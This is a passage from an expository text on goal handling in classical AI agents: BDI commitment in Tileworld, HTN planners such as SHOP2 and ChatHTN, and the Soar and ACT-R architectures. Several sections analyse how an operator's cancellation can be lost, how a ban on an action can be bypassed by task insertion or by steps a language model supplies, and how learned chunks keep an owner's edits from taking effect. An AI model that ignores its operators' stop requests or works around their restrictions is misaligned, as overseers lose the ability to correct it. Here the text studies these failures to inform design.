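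The agents in these experiments could all have the same stored goal, such as reaching the hole in the top corner. If a new hole opened two steps away, the cautious agent might turn towards it while the bold agent walked past. To predict what an agent would do, a person would need to know its goal, its plan and its reconsideration policy, which is the rule for when it checks whether to keep its intention.

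The game was also much simpler than a real delivery. The agents knew the whole grid perfectly and without effort, and they planned for only one hole at a time. Because they could not have false beliefs about a hole, the results concern when to reconsider and do not cover the errors that troubled Shakey.

### Policies that choose when to think

Pollack's group later made the game richer. The robot had to keep itself fueled, could stockpile tiles, and earned more for filling a hole with tiles of the matching shape. Pollack's *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy* compared 14 degrees of commitment in this world at 11 rates of change, with 51 runs for each combination. The most committed agent scored higher on average than the least committed one at every rate. The difference was not enormous, and at the slowest and fastest rates it was not statistically significant.

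Commitment helped most at intermediate speeds. In a slow world, few new options appear, and the agent usually has time to consider them. As the world speeds up, the agent loses more by stopping to think about every option, so the filter helps more. In a very fast world, however, the agent completes so few tasks that each missed opportunity matters more. Cautious agents did better in some of Kinny and Georgeff's settings, but Pollack found no speed at which they did. The two groups used different worlds and somewhat different kinds of filtering, so neither result gives a general rule for how bold an agent should be.

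In all of this work the designer fixed the policy in advance. Schut and Wooldridge, in *Principles of Intention Reconsideration*, had the agent choose during the run whether to think or act. It estimated how many new holes had appeared since it last reconsidered, from a figure for how fast the world changed, and reconsidered if

distance to the target > average distance to a square ÷ estimated number of new holes.

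The right-hand side is a rough estimate of the distance to the nearest new hole. If the average distance is 10 and the agent expects two new holes, the estimate is 5, so an agent four steps from its target carries on and one seven steps away stops to deliberate.

Schut and Wooldridge tested this adaptive agent on a 20-by-20 grid against a bold and a cautious one. When planning took no time, the adaptive agent was the most effective at every rate of change. When a plan took four time steps, it was about as effective as the bold agent but made far fewer moves. It also became less committed as planning took longer. Schut and Wooldridge explain that more can change while an agent is planning, so it is better to replan sooner. Kinny and Georgeff's results suggest the opposite, that agents should be bolder when planning takes longer, but their agents could not adjust how often they replanned. The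 adaptive agent also had a considerable advantage, since the researchers told it how fast holes appeared and disappeared, and those rates stayed the same throughout a run.

With Simon Parsons, they also used a Markov decision process to optimise the choice of when to reconsider. This is a model that lists every state, the probable results of every action, and the rewards, so that an algorithm can compute the best action for each state. Simari and Parsons, in *On Approximating the Best Decision for an Autonomous Agent*, tried to use such a model for the whole game, to find out how far BDI agents fell short of the best possible play. An n-by-n grid has n² positions for the agent, and each square may or may not contain a hole, so the number of states is

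n² × 2^(n²).

A 3-by-3 grid has 4,608 possible states, and a 5-by-5 grid has 838,860,800, which is about the limit for exact calculation. A 20-by-20 grid has about 10^123.

They therefore used approximations, such as an agent that considered only the three nearest holes. On a 7-by-7 grid, this agent beat the adaptive BDI agent even when planning took the BDI agent no time. On the 20-by-20 grid, the BDI agent did better, and much better when the world changed slowly. Simari and Parsons call the work preliminary. It suggests that committing to one goal at a time lowers performance somewhat where better methods are feasible, but helps in worlds too large for those methods.

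In *Robots with the Best of Intentions* (1999), Parsons, Pettersson and colleagues used events to decide when a simulated robot should reconsider its goal. The robot, Milou, had to fetch potato crisps from rooms A and B for testing in a laboratory. Its navigation system continuously reported two numbers between 0 and 1, one for how far Milou had achieved its current goal and one for how adequate its plan was. When Milou found the main door to A closed, the plan's adequacy fell to 0. The navigation system found another route through a cluttered corridor, but rated it only about 0.2. The drop in adequacy prompted the BDI part of the program to reconsider, and it sent Milou to B first. On the way back the door was still closed and the rating fell again, but there was no longer an alternative, so the program kept the goal and sent Milou through the corridor.

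### A goal with a reason attached

The Tileworld experiments measured how well agents collected points, and no person tried to make an agent drop its goal in any of them. But the commitment policies they tested also affect whether a person can do so, because an agent that doesn't reconsider its goal will not act on a reason to drop it.

A robot with a fanatical commitment to getting a parcel to room 12 may drop that goal only when it believes that the parcel has arrived or never will. An operator who wants the robot to stop, and can't switch it off, has to make it believe one of those things, perhaps by hiding the parcel.

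The condition q offers a more honest way out. Suppose that Ana, who runs the post room, sends the robot off, and that the programmer has stored:

- **p:** the parcel is in room 12.
- **q:** Ana still wants the parcel in room 12.

While the robot is in the corridor, Ana learns that the recipient has moved, and types a cancellation. If everything works, this happens:

1. The message arrives, and the program replaces the belief q with the belief ¬q.
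2. The agent reconsiders, finds that its reason has gone, and drops the goal.
3. It also drops the subgoals of reaching room 12 and riding the lift. This works only if the programmer has made each subgoal relative to the goal above it, which is how Levesque and colleagues mostly use q.
4. The robot turns to its next goal.

The parcel is still in the gripper. The stored goal covered only the parcel's arrival in room 12, so the programmer needs another plan for abandoned deliveries, such as returning the parcel to the post room.

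The second step also needs some programming. The formula requires the agent to keep the goal until it believes ¬q, after which the agent may drop it but does not have to. A programmer who wants Ana's cancellation to be binding has to add a rule that requires the agent to drop the goal.

### How a stop request gets lost

The robot's belief may never change. If Ana cancels while the robot is in the lift without a radio signal, it still believes q when the doors open. Even if the robot begins to doubt that Ana wants the delivery, the formula requires it to keep the goal, because doubting q is not the same as believing ¬q.

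A programmer can reduce this risk by changing the reason, q, to "Ana has confirmed the delivery within the last ten minutes". If Ana then goes ten minutes without confirming, q becomes false, and the robot needs only a clock to detect this. Levesque and colleagues mention an expiry date as one possible use of q. But the robot will also abandon deliveries that Ana still wants whenever she is too busy to confirm them or the radio fails.

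An acknowledgement helps as well. Levesque and colleagues describe a convoy in which driver A leads driver B until B recognises the way home. If both had only private intentions, B could turn off without telling A. Under their definition of joint commitment, a partner who finds out that the goal has been achieved or is impossible must therefore make this known to the other. Ending the commitment because the reason for it has gone also requires both partners to share that belief. Ana would therefore wait for the robot to reply "cancelled", and go after it if no reply came. The theory assumes that partners can always reach such agreement, but this can fail when the robot is in a lift.

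The filter can also discard the request. Suppose the program treats Ana's message as a new option, "take the parcel back to the post room", with a value of 30 points. The delivery is worth 50, and the override admits a conflicting option only if it is worth at least 20 points more than the current plan, so Ana's option would need to be worth 70 to be considered. The filter rejects it because it conflicts with the delivery, even though Ana sent the message to stop the delivery. The programmer can avoid this by storing her message as a belief about q, which does not have to compete with the plan, or by letting every stop request through the override.

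The agent may also receive the message and store it correctly, but consider it too late. In the control loop that Schut and Wooldridge describe, the agent updates its beliefs on every turn but reviews its intentions only when its reconsideration policy requires it. Suppose the delivery takes 40 steps of one second each, and Ana cancels after the fifth. A bold robot continues for another 35 seconds and delivers the parcel. During that time, its memory holds both the belief that Ana no longer wants the delivery and an active intention to make it.

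Making the robot cautious would fix this, but if each full reconsideration takes half a second, 40 of them add 20 seconds to every delivery. The adaptive rule makes reconsideration less likely as the target gets closer. That makes sense for collecting holes, but it also means the robot is most likely to miss a cancellation that comes late. Milou's program would miss a cancellation that arrived only as a change in what the operator wanted, because neither of the two numbers it used to decide when to reconsider measured that.

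The robot could work like Kinny and Georgeff's bold agent that watched its target. Before each step, it can check whether it believes ¬q, and reconsider fully only if it does. This check takes far less time than comparing options and making a new plan, so the robot can stay bold about everything else. But the check catches only messages that the program translates into ¬q. If Ana types "Is that the right parcel?" and the program has no rule for turning a question into a doubt about the delivery, the robot will carry on to room 12.

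## SHOP2 and Bridge Baron, where people wrote how tasks may be carried out

Suppose Ana wants the robot to stay off the ramp when it is carrying glass. The goal in(parcel,room12) describes only the result, so a planner working from it may use the ramp. Hierarchical task network (HTN) planning, which Earl Sacerdoti and Austin Tate developed in the 1970s, gives people more control over how tasks are done. They write down the permitted ways of doing each task, and the planner has to build its plan from those.

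PRS also relied on procedures that people had written, but it chose among them while acting. An HTN planner normally works out the whole plan first, so if it reaches a dead end, it can try something else and lose only computing time.

### From a task to a list of actions

An HTN planner starts with a state and a list of tasks instead of a goal condition. A primitive task is an action that the agent can carry out directly, and it has an operator with preconditions and effects, much as in STRIPS. The agent can't carry out a compound task directly, so the planner replaces it with smaller tasks. A method describes one way to do this and consists of the task it applies to, a precondition, and the subtasks. The planner keeps replacing compound tasks until only primitive ones remain, and these form the plan.

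Dana Nau's group at the University of Maryland built a planner of this kind called SHOP, the Simple Hierarchical Ordered Planner. It plans tasks in the order in which the agent will later do them. As Nau, Cao and colleagues (2000), in *SHOP and M-SHOP*, point out, it therefore knows the complete state of its modelled world at every step. The procedure is short:

1. If the task list is empty, return the plan.
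2. Otherwise take the first task. If it is primitive and its preconditions hold, add the action to the plan, update the state, remove the task and go back to step 1.
3. If the task is compound, choose a method for it whose precondition holds, put the method's subtasks in its place and go back to step 1.
4. If no operator or method applies, return to the most recent choice and try another option. If no options are left, report failure.

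Nau (2012), in *Hierarchical Task Network Planning*, gives the example of someone at home who has $20 and wants to go to a park 8 miles away. Of the two travel methods, walking requires a distance of at most 2 miles, and taking a taxi requires enough cash for the fare, which is $1.50 plus $0.50 a mile.

| Tasks left | Place and cash | What SHOP does |
|---|---|---|
| travel from home to the park | home, $20 | rejects walking, because 8 > 2; accepts the taxi, because 20 ≥ 1.50 + 0.50 × 8 = 5.50 |
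| call taxi, ride, pay driver | home, $20 | adds "call taxi" to the plan |
| ride, pay driver | home, $20 | adds "ride" |
| pay driver | park, $20 | adds "pay driver" |
| none | park, $14.50 | returns the three actions |

If the person had only $5 in cash, neither method would apply, and SHOP would report failure even if the person were willing to walk for three hours.

In a longer example, the task is to travel from Maryland to a laboratory in Toulouse. The method for air travel has four subtasks: buy a ticket, travel to the local airport, fly, and travel from the arrival airport to the destination. The planner first tries a ticket from Baltimore, cannot complete the plan, and goes back to try Dulles. The trips to and from the airports are also travel tasks, so the planner can use the taxi method for them.

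### Plans that the methods leave out

In the park example, the 2-mile limit belongs to the walking method. Suppose the walking action itself has no limit. Walking to the park would then take one action, while the taxi takes three, so a planner looking for the fewest actions that make "the person is at the park" true would choose the eight-mile walk. SHOP can't return that plan because the only method that contains the walking action doesn't apply, so in this case the restriction does what its author wanted.

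It can also exclude plans that the author would have liked. Nau describes an agent that has to fetch two objects from the same place. If the method for fetching is to walk there, pick up the object and walk back, SHOP plans two round trips with six actions in total, although the agent could pick up both objects on one trip with four. SHOP finds the shorter plan only if someone writes a separate method for fetching two things at once. Its successor, SHOP2, can interleave the subtasks of different tasks, so it can combine the errands if the methods also allow the agent to stay put when it has already arrived.

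Nau, Au and colleagues (2011) explain in *SHOP2* that the planner searches only what it can reach through its methods. Two rival planners, TLPlan and TALPlanner, instead use rules that people write about which states to avoid, and they may try anything the rules don't prohibit.

### Banning taxis

Suppose the owner of the travel planner wants to stop it from using taxis, and deletes the taxi method. The task is still to travel to the park, and the program still contains the actions of calling a taxi, riding in it and paying the driver. But deleting the method is enough, because no other method leads to those actions. SHOP reports failure, and the person stays at home.

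Removing the taxi method also stops the trip to Toulouse. The air-travel method creates the task of getting to the airport, and without the taxi method, the planner can do that only if the airport is within 2 miles. Someone reading the taxi method alone would not see that air travel depended on it.

An owner who objects to taxis only after dark could add "it is light" to the taxi method's precondition. This works as long as every taxi ride comes from that method. If another programmer has written a business-trip method that lists "call taxi, ride, pay driver" directly, the planner can still send people home by taxi at midnight. Putting the condition on the ride action itself prevents this, since every plan with a taxi ride has to use that action.

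With a planner like TLPlan, the owner could write a rule against taxis instead. The planner would then look for any other way to reach the park, including the eight-mile walk. If the owner leaves out a prohibition, this kind of planner can do something nobody considered, whereas a planner restricted to permitted methods usually finds no plan when a method is missing.

### Checking the methods before use

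An owner might want to know in advance whether a set of methods could ever produce a plan that includes a taxi ride. This is easy to work out for the two travel methods, because they allow only two kinds of plan, but it is impossible in general.

In *HTN Planning*, Erol, Hendler and Nau (1994) analysed how the difficulty of planning depends on the conditions placed on task networks. They showed that HTN planning is strictly more expressive than planning with STRIPS operators. Nau illustrates this with a task t and two methods. One replaces t with the actions a, then b. The other replaces t with a, then t, then b. The possible plans are ab, aabb, aaabbb and so on, all with equal numbers of a's and b's. If a is a step out and b a step back, every plan returns to where it began. No classical planning problem has exactly this set of solutions, because a classical planner has a fixed, finite set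 of states and so can't keep track of an unlimited number of a's.

This expressiveness makes the question "does any plan exist for this task?" undecidable, meaning that no program can answer it correctly for every set of methods. A systematic search will find a plan if there is one, but may go on forever if there is none. The owner's question about taxis is also undecidable, since a programmer could put a taxi ride after a task for which nobody can tell whether a plan exists. A search may never be able to confirm the reassuring answer, that no plan ever includes a taxi ride.

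This is less serious in practice. If no method reachable from the task mentions the ride action, no plan can contain it, and a simple program can check that. The check can raise false alarms, because it also counts methods whose preconditions never hold. Authors can also avoid methods that lead back to their own task, or give all subtasks a fixed order. A fixed order makes the question decidable, although computing the answer may take impractically long. But SHOP and SHOP2 also allow numerical calculations and calls to other programs, which can make the question undecidable again.

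### Four hundred methods for playing bridge

The best-known early success of HTN planning was in contract bridge. In this card game, one player, the declarer, plays their own cards and their partner's, which lie face up on the table. The declarer can't see the two opponents' cards, so a program that considered every possible play would have to examine about 2.3 × 10^24 outcomes for an average deal.

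Smith, Nau and Throop (1998), in *Success in Spades*, describe a planner called Tignum 2 that considered tactics instead of single cards. One of its tasks was the finesse. In their example, the declarer's partner has the ace and queen of hearts, and an opponent has the king. The declarer leads a low heart towards the queen. If the king is with the opponent who plays before the queen, the queen can win the trick. If it is with the other opponent, the queen loses. The program valued these outcomes at +620 and −200 points and considered them about equally likely, so the finesse was worth about

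0.5 × 620 + 0.5 × (−200) = 210.

Bridge Baron chose the finesse because playing the certain winners first was worth −100. It followed only such tactics, which reduced the average number of outcomes to about 26,000.

People had to write all of the tactics. The version in the commercial program Bridge Baron 8 had 91 task names and at least 400 methods. One graduate student did the programming, with advice from others on what to include. He began in earnest in 1991, abandoned nearly all of his nine thousand lines of code in 1993, and had a successful version by February 1997. That version, Tignum 2, still had no methods for endplays and squeezes, two advanced techniques that the team left out because they are rare, so it could never plan a squeeze, even when one was clearly the right play.

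On 1,000 random deals, Tignum 2 beat an older Bridge Baron as declarer by 250 to 191, with 559 ties. In July 1997, a pre-release of Bridge Baron 8 won a world championship for bridge programs against four others. That win is weaker evidence of the program's strength than it seems. Levy (1997), in *1997 Baron Barclay World Computer Bridge Championship*, reports that the final was level with three deals to go and that Bridge Baron won by 22 international match points (IMPs). The runner-up, Q-Plus, had done best in the event against human players. Ginsberg (2011), in *GIB*, gives the typical swing on a single deal between equal pairs as 5.5 IMPs. Over the final's 32 deals, luck alone would typically produce a margin of about 5.5 × √32 ≈ 31 IMPs, more than Bridge Baron's 22.

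Ginsberg estimates that planning improved Bridge Baron by about a third of an IMP per deal, compared with a gap of about 1.5 IMPs between an average club player and an expert. His own program, GIB, already chose its cards by brute-force search when it came last in 1997. Later versions played the cards at expert level, and the other competitive programs switched to search. According to Smith, Nau and Throop, however, all later commercial releases of Bridge Baron used the planner.

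### The 2002 planning competition

SHOP2 solved 899 of 904 problems in the 2002 International Planning Competition, more than any of the other 13 planners, and received one of the top four awards. But it competed in a track where teams could add their own knowledge of each domain. The fully automated planners used only the operators that the organisers supplied in PDDL, the standard notation for planning problems.

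TLPlan, with its hand-written prohibitions, solved 894 problems. The result therefore favours hand-written knowledge in general, but provides little evidence about whether methods are better than prohibitions. *The 3rd International Planning Competition* (2011) describes rules for TALPlanner so effective that the program hardly had to search. In such cases, the people who wrote the rules had already worked out much of how to solve the problems.

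Nau and colleagues write that they spent a great deal of effort on SHOP2's methods. A program translated the PDDL operators, but they added the problem-solving knowledge by hand. They had reason to be careful, because in the 2000 competition they had written everything for SHOP by hand and made mistakes in two domains. SHOP returned incorrect plans, and the judges disqualified it from those domains.

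Some of the knowledge concerned what the plans should optimise. In one domain, planes could "fly" or "zoom", and zooming was faster but used more fuel. Nau and colleagues point out that if the aim is always to save fuel, the author can write methods in which planes never zoom. The preference for saving fuel is then in the methods, as it was in the plan library of OASIS. So if the owner later changed the stated aim to saving time, the planes would still never zoom until someone rewrote the methods.

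Hand-written methods had advantages beyond speed. The team found the transport domain it designed for the competition fairly easy to describe with methods, but needed several months to express it in PDDL. Developers have used SHOP2 to plan air operations, cyber security and synthetic biology experiments, among other things, according to *Provenance-Based Assessment of Plans in Context* (2020).

### A finished task without a result

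The disqualification in 2000 reflects a basic weakness. In standard HTN planning, a plan counts as correct if the planner derived it from the methods and each action's preconditions hold. If someone had typed "museum" instead of "park" in the taxi method's ride, SHOP would have returned a plan that ends at the museum and treated the travel task as complete, because the task, much like the procedural goals in PRS, has no end state to test.

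One remedy is a goal task, which is a task to make a condition true. Nau outlines how to build one from ordinary methods. For every operator that can make the condition true, the domain author adds a method whose subtasks are to achieve the operator's preconditions and then apply it. The planner then has a definite result to achieve and no longer depends on the domain author having foreseen the route. But in the park example, walking makes "the person is at the park" true, so the eight-mile walk is allowed again.

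Task insertion is another remedy, in which the planner may add actions that no method calls for. Suppose the only task is to have a picnic in the park, which requires being there. A standard HTN planner would fail if no method included the journey. With task insertion, it could add the taxi ride even if the owner had deleted the taxi method, because the actions would still be available. *On the Decidability of HTN Planning with Task Insertion* proves that unrestricted insertion also makes it decidable whether a plan exists. Task insertion helps the planner cope with gaps in its methods, but the owner can no longer prevent an action by leaving it out of them.

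### Methods from a language model

*ChatHTN* (Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo, 2025) describes a planner that uses a language model to fill gaps in its methods. The planner works like SHOP until it reaches a compound task for which no method leads to a plan. It then sends ChatGPT the task, the current state and the available operators, and asks it to break the task into steps. A second query turns the answer into a list of operators. In one example, a package has to travel by truck, plane and truck again, but the planner has no method for the flight. ChatGPT supplies the actions for the flight, and the ordinary planner plans the rest.

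ChatGPT's suggestions can be wrong, so the planner tests them. Whoever writes the domain has to declare the effects of each compound task, which standard HTN planning does not require. For the flight, the declared effect is that the package is at the destination airport. After each breakdown, the planner inserts a "verifier task", an action that changes nothing and has those effects as its precondition. If the package would not be at the airport, the verifier fails and the planner rejects that attempt. Muñoz-Avila and colleagues had to add verifiers after the human-written methods too, because these methods, although correct on their own, sometimes produced wrong plans when combined with ChatGPT's steps.

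They tested the planner on one problem in each of three domains: parcel transport, a household robot, and search and rescue. They removed single methods or all the methods for one task, and allowed five attempts per case. The planner solved every case, though one transport case took all five attempts. When they made a problem unsolvable, ChatGPT still proposed steps, and the verifiers rejected them. The tests support the claim that the verifiers catch wrong results, but three problems are too few to show how often the planner would succeed elsewhere.

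The verifiers check only the declared effects, and only in the planner's model of the world. A flight that uses a plane reserved for another shipment would pass if the package ended up in the right place and no operator's precondition mentioned the reservation. Deleting the taxi method would probably not enforce the owner's ban on taxis either. The experiment removed methods to test whether the planner could manage without them, and it usually could. ChatGPT would still be given the three taxi actions among the operators and would probably suggest them. The resulting plan would pass the verifier, because the person would be at the park. To ban taxis, the owner would have to remove the ride action or add a precondition to it.

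*Online Learning of HTN Methods for integrated LLM-HTN Planning* (Xu and Muñoz-Avila, 2025) extended the system to turn each of ChatGPT's breakdowns into a general method and store it. In two domains, this reduced the number of queries to ChatGPT, and the planner solved at least as many problems as before. The owner can read a stored method before the planner uses it again. But if the owner deletes it, the planner may query ChatGPT the next time it needs one, get the same answer, and store it again.

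## Soar and ACT-R, where subgoals arose during thinking

People write the methods that give an HTN planner its subtasks and the plans that give a BDI agent its subgoals. Soar creates a subgoal itself whenever its rules fail to settle the next step. Allen Newell, who had worked on GPS, built Soar with John Laird and Paul Rosenbloom in the early 1980s. It is a cognitive architecture, a fixed set of memories and procedures on which people build agents by adding knowledge. Developers have used Soar since 1983, and the current version is 9.6.5, according to the *Introduction* chapter of its manual.

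### Proposing, selecting and applying an operator

Laird (2022), in *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture*, describes the program's present form. An agent's skills are if-then rules that respond to working memory, which contains its goals, the data from its sensors and the intermediate results of its reasoning. "Operator" has a wider meaning than in STRIPS and covers any step the agent can take, from moving a block to adding two numbers. STRIPS described each operator in one place, but in Soar separate rules propose an operator, compare it with others and carry it out. They work in a cycle:

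1. Soar adds new sensor data to working memory.
2. All the matching rules for this phase fire. Some propose operators, and others state preferences, for instance that one operator is better than another or that Soar should reject it.
3. A fixed procedure weighs the preferences and selects one operator.
4. The rules for that operator carry it out, by changing working memory or by creating a motor command.
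5. Soar sends out any commands and starts again.

A proposal lasts only as long as its conditions hold. If a robot's rules propose moving forward and somebody steps in front of it, the proposal disappears.

Soar has no set format for goals. The programmer decides what a goal looks like in working memory, and the goal affects behaviour only if a rule tests it. So McDermott's advice to rename the data structure and see how the program uses it also applies to Soar.

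### A tie between three moves

Soar's selection procedure can fail in several ways, known as impasses. A state no-change occurs when no rule proposes an operator. A tie occurs when the preferences don't single out one operator, and a conflict occurs when they contradict each other. An operator no-change occurs when the same operator stays selected from one cycle to the next, usually because the agent has no rules for carrying it out.

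Soar responds to every impasse by creating a substate, a new area of working memory where the agent can work on the problem. Laird notes that Soar's developers have also called this a subgoal. *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar* (2022) explains that a substate contains a description of the impasse and a link to the state above it. The agent can then plan, search its memories, ask a person or, as in *CogRec* (2025), ask a language model.

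Take the three blocks again, with C on A, both A and B on the table, and the goal On(A,B). Rules propose the three possible moves, but suppose nobody has written rules for comparing them. Soar records a tie between the three operators in a substate. There the agent can use its own model of the blocks to try each move without touching them:

| Move tried | Imagined result | Moves still needed |
|---|---|---|
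| C to the table | A and B are both clear | 1 |
| C onto B | A is clear, but C covers B | 2 |
| B onto C | B and C are both on top of A | 3 |

If the agent can't choose between the moves that follow one of these, another tie arises and Soar creates another substate below the first. Eventually the agent marks moving C to the table as best by adding a preference to the original state. The selection procedure can now choose that move, and Soar deletes the substate and everything in it except the preference.

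Events can also end an impasse. In Laird's example, a person takes away all the blocks but one while the agent is still choosing among them. The other proposals disappear, leaving only one operator, and the agent carries on.

### Chunking

When a substate produces a result, Soar can learn from it through a process called chunking. It traces back through the rules that led to the result and collects the facts in the original state on which they depended. These facts become the conditions of a new rule, and the result becomes its action. Where it can, Soar puts variables in place of particular objects. Simplified, the rule for the blocks would be:

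*If the goal is to have x on y, z is on x, both y and z are clear, and an operator proposes moving z to the table, then that operator is best.*

Soar calls this rule a chunk. The next time the agent is in a similar position, the chunk fires during the comparison phase, so no tie or substate arises. The chunk also works for other blocks. Some agents can compress hundreds of rule firings into one this way, according to *Procedural Knowledge Learning*, another chapter of the Soar manual.

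Learning makes the agent faster, but a person can read less about why it acts. Somebody who pauses the program during the tie can find the three options, their imagined results and the number of moves that each would leave. After learning, they would find only the proposals and a preference for one of them. They could look up the chunk in long-term memory and read its conditions, but these don't include the reason for the choice, which was that the move leaves both blocks clear, so that A can go onto B next. MYCIN's rules had the same gap because the physicians who supplied them had left out the steps between a finding and a decision, whereas Soar removes the steps itself.

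Soar's episodic memory doesn't fill this gap, because the snapshot it saves after every decision covers only the top state and omits the reasoning in the substates. Developers can instead use the "explain" and "visualize" commands to examine the rule firings behind a chunk. This helps when they know which chunk caused the action and want to find out where it came from.

Chunking can also keep an edit to the program from taking effect. Suppose the table is getting crowded, and the owner changes the scoring in the substate so that each block on the table counts against a move. An agent that has already learned the chunk would keep moving C to the table, because it no longer reaches the substate where the new scoring applies. The owner would have to find and delete the chunk too. Changing the goal works better, since the chunk tests the goal. If the owner replaces On(A,B) with On(B,A), the chunk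 doesn't match, and the tie returns.

### A rule that gives up too soon

A chunk can be too general if Soar leaves out a condition that the original choice depended on. Suppose a delivery robot has lost track of a parcel. In a substate, it can search its memories of the post room, the lift and the corridor, or it can conclude that the parcel is lost. The programmer has given the last option the preference "worst", so the robot tries it only after the others. The searches find nothing, so the robot concludes that the parcel is lost.

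Older versions of chunking traced the rules that produced the conclusion but not the preferences that had put the other options first. The resulting chunk might be "if the parcel is not in the gripper, it is lost". The robot would then give up on the next missing parcel without searching.

Soar's manual also describes agents in which a preference rule contains part of the test for a correct result. For example, a robot might put block C on block D instead of the table because one rule gives D preference when its paint is dry. If Soar left that preference out of the trace, the chunk would put C on D even when the paint was wet.

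Soar's developers originally treated this as a matter of good programming. In a well-designed agent, preferences inside a substate were supposed only to speed up the search, while the proposals and goal tests were supposed to guarantee a correct result. But programmers had sensible reasons to break this rule, so the current version also traces the preferences that were necessary for a selection and adds the facts behind them to the chunk's conditions. In the second example, the chunk would now require D's paint to be dry.

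Soar also often learned rules that were too specific. In Soar 9.4, an arithmetic agent learned 1,263 rules for cases such as a subtraction column with 0 above 7 and particular digits in the columns beside it. In version 9.6, the same agent learns eight rules, which a person can check much more easily. These rules use variables for the digits and conditions such as "the upper digit is smaller than the lower one".

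Laird writes that the new method makes chunks correct relative to the reasoning in the substate and as general as that reasoning allows. If the agent's model of the blocks is wrong, though, the chunk will preserve the mistake. Soar also doesn't use chunking where numeric preferences decided the choice. These numbers represent how much reward the agent expects from an operator, and the agent can adjust them through reinforcement learning. A person can read a number and the conditions under which it applies, but can't use it to explain any of the many past rewards it combines. Learning new rules is off by default, so a developer can keep a fixed set of rules.

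### Simulated pilots

The operator no-change impasse lets an agent handle large tasks. Laird gives the example of a robot that selects "fetch" but has no rule to carry it out directly. Soar creates a substate, in which other rules propose finding the object, going to it, picking it up and returning. Some of these steps need their own substates, and this continues until the agent reaches simple movements.

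The resulting subgoals resemble an HTN planner's breakdown of a task, but no written method lists the steps in order. Soar chooses each step when it reaches it, using the rules that match at that moment. It can therefore respond to changes partway through a task, but someone who wants to know how it will fetch a cup has no single method to read.

TacAir-Soar applied these ideas to military training by flying simulated aircraft. *Automated Intelligent Pilots for Combat Flight Simulation* (Jones, Laird and colleagues, 1999) describes a system that carried out hierarchies of goals and plans in real time, communicated with people and other simulated forces, and accepted new orders in flight. In a 1997 exercise called Synthetic Theater of War, it flew all the US fixed-wing aircraft for 48 hours without a break. This is good evidence that a Soar program could keep many agents working in a changing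 situation, but weaker evidence of how well they would have flown real aircraft, since a simulation avoids much of the difficulty of linking symbols to the world.

### The perfect goal stack

While a Soar agent works in a substate, the states above it remain complete in working memory. This is useful for a program that acts as a pilot, but it is a poor model of people, who often forget what they were doing.

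The psychologist John Anderson and others at Carnegie Mellon University developed ACT-R (Adaptive Control of Thought–Rational), a cognitive architecture for modelling human thought, including how long people take and what mistakes they make. Its early versions kept goals on a stack, as PRS did with its intentions, so finishing a subgoal brought back the goal underneath. *Interrupting Problem Solving* notes that a suspended goal was always available immediately and without error.

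Altmann and Trafton (2002), in *Memory for goals*, argue that this structure began as a convenience. Early researchers wanted to study the order in which people take steps to solve problems, so they assumed that old goals would be available when needed. Later psychologists treated the assumption as a finding about the mind and designed experiments around the "special status" of goals. But when a task allows several orders, people don't reliably return to their newest goal first. They also systematically forget certain kinds of goals, such as retrieving the original from a photocopier after making copies.

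Anderson's own experiments supported the same conclusion. He and Scott Douglass studied people solving the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle that involves moving disks between three pegs, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Hodgetts and Jones report in *Interruption of the Tower of London Task* that people in that study took longer to retrieve older goals and forgot them more often. Anderson and Douglass concluded in 2001 that a model of the mind needs no separate goal stack.

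By 2004, ACT-R had a goal buffer instead, which holds a single unit of information. Suspended goals go into ordinary memory with the model's other knowledge, and the model can fail to retrieve them. Anderson, Bothell and colleagues, in *An Integrated Theory of the Mind*, illustrate the buffer's purpose with a person who sees the numbers 64 and 36. The person could add them, subtract them or dial them on a phone, and the goal determines which. *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents* (2026) still lists the goal buffer among ACT-R's main parts, next to buffers for memory, perception and movement.

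### How a goal fades

ACT-R gives each item in memory a number called its activation. The basic part of it depends on when the model used the item:

B = ln(t₁^−0.5 + t₂^−0.5 + …),

where each t is the number of seconds since one use. Suppose someone is writing a letter when the phone rings, and they last thought of the goal "finish the letter" 4 and 25 seconds ago. Its activation is

ln(4^−0.5 + 25^−0.5) = ln(0.5 + 0.2) ≈ −0.36.

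After 96 more seconds on the phone, the same two uses are 100 and 121 seconds old, and the activation is

ln(100^−0.5 + 121^−0.5) ≈ ln(0.1 + 0.091) ≈ −1.66.

ACT-R adds random noise to these values and retrieves an item only if the total is above a threshold. With a threshold of −1 and a typical amount of noise, the chance of retrieving the letter goal falls from about 83% to 16%.

Newer goals also compete with it. If the caller asked for an invoice, and the person has thought of that only once, 9 seconds ago, the goal "find the invoice" has an activation of ln(9^−0.5) ≈ −1.10. This is higher than the letter goal's activation, although the person has thought of the letter twice.

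A reminder can reverse this. Anderson and colleagues add a second term for each thing the person is attending to, equal to its share of attention times the strength of its link to the goal. They often set that strength to about 2 − ln(number of linked items). If the half-written page has half the person's attention and is linked only to the letter goal, it adds 0.5 × 2 = 1 and raises the goal to −0.66, above the invoice. A desk lamp with the same share of attention but links to five tasks would add only about 0.2, which isn't enough.

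Altmann and Trafton built their model of goals on these principles. They use a simpler formula for activation, ln(n/√T), where n is how often a person has retrieved the goal and T is its age in seconds. The most active goal directs behaviour, so a person has to retrieve a new goal repeatedly until it is more active than the old ones. At ten retrievals a second, two seconds of retrieval would give an activation of ln(20/√2) ≈ 2.65. After eight more seconds without use, it would fall to ln(20/√10) ≈ 1.84. Strengthening a goal for longer makes it easier to remember but also more likely to interfere once it is finished.

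### Timing the Tower of Hanoi

Altmann and Trafton tested the model against times and errors that Anderson and others had published in 1993. The participants had learned to plan by starting from the largest disk. For example, to move disk 4 to peg C when all four disks are on peg A, they first need to get disk 3 to B. That requires moving disk 2 to C, which requires moving disk 1 to B, and disk 1 is free to move.

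A perfect solution takes 15 moves. People took about 2 seconds over moves that needed no planning, but 9.7 seconds over the first move, 6.6 over the ninth and 5.4 over the thirteenth. At these three moves they had to plan for the next large disk, and the plans contained four, three and two goals respectively. Subtracting 2 seconds for the move itself and dividing by the number of goals gives 1.5 to 1.9 seconds per goal. In the model, this is the time taken to form and strengthen each goal.

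The model's simulated times accounted for 99% of the variation in the four-disk times and 95% in the five-disk times. When Altmann and Trafton stopped it from retrieving old goals, so that it had to plan again from the largest disk, the five-disk figure fell to 52%. The model's fit therefore depended on remembered goals. But a rival model with a perfect goal stack fitted the times equally well, so researchers couldn't tell from the times alone which kind of memory people have.

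The errors were more informative. A program with a perfect stack always finishes in the fewest possible moves. Altmann and Trafton fixed all their settings after fitting the times, and then used the model to predict how many moves people would take on average:

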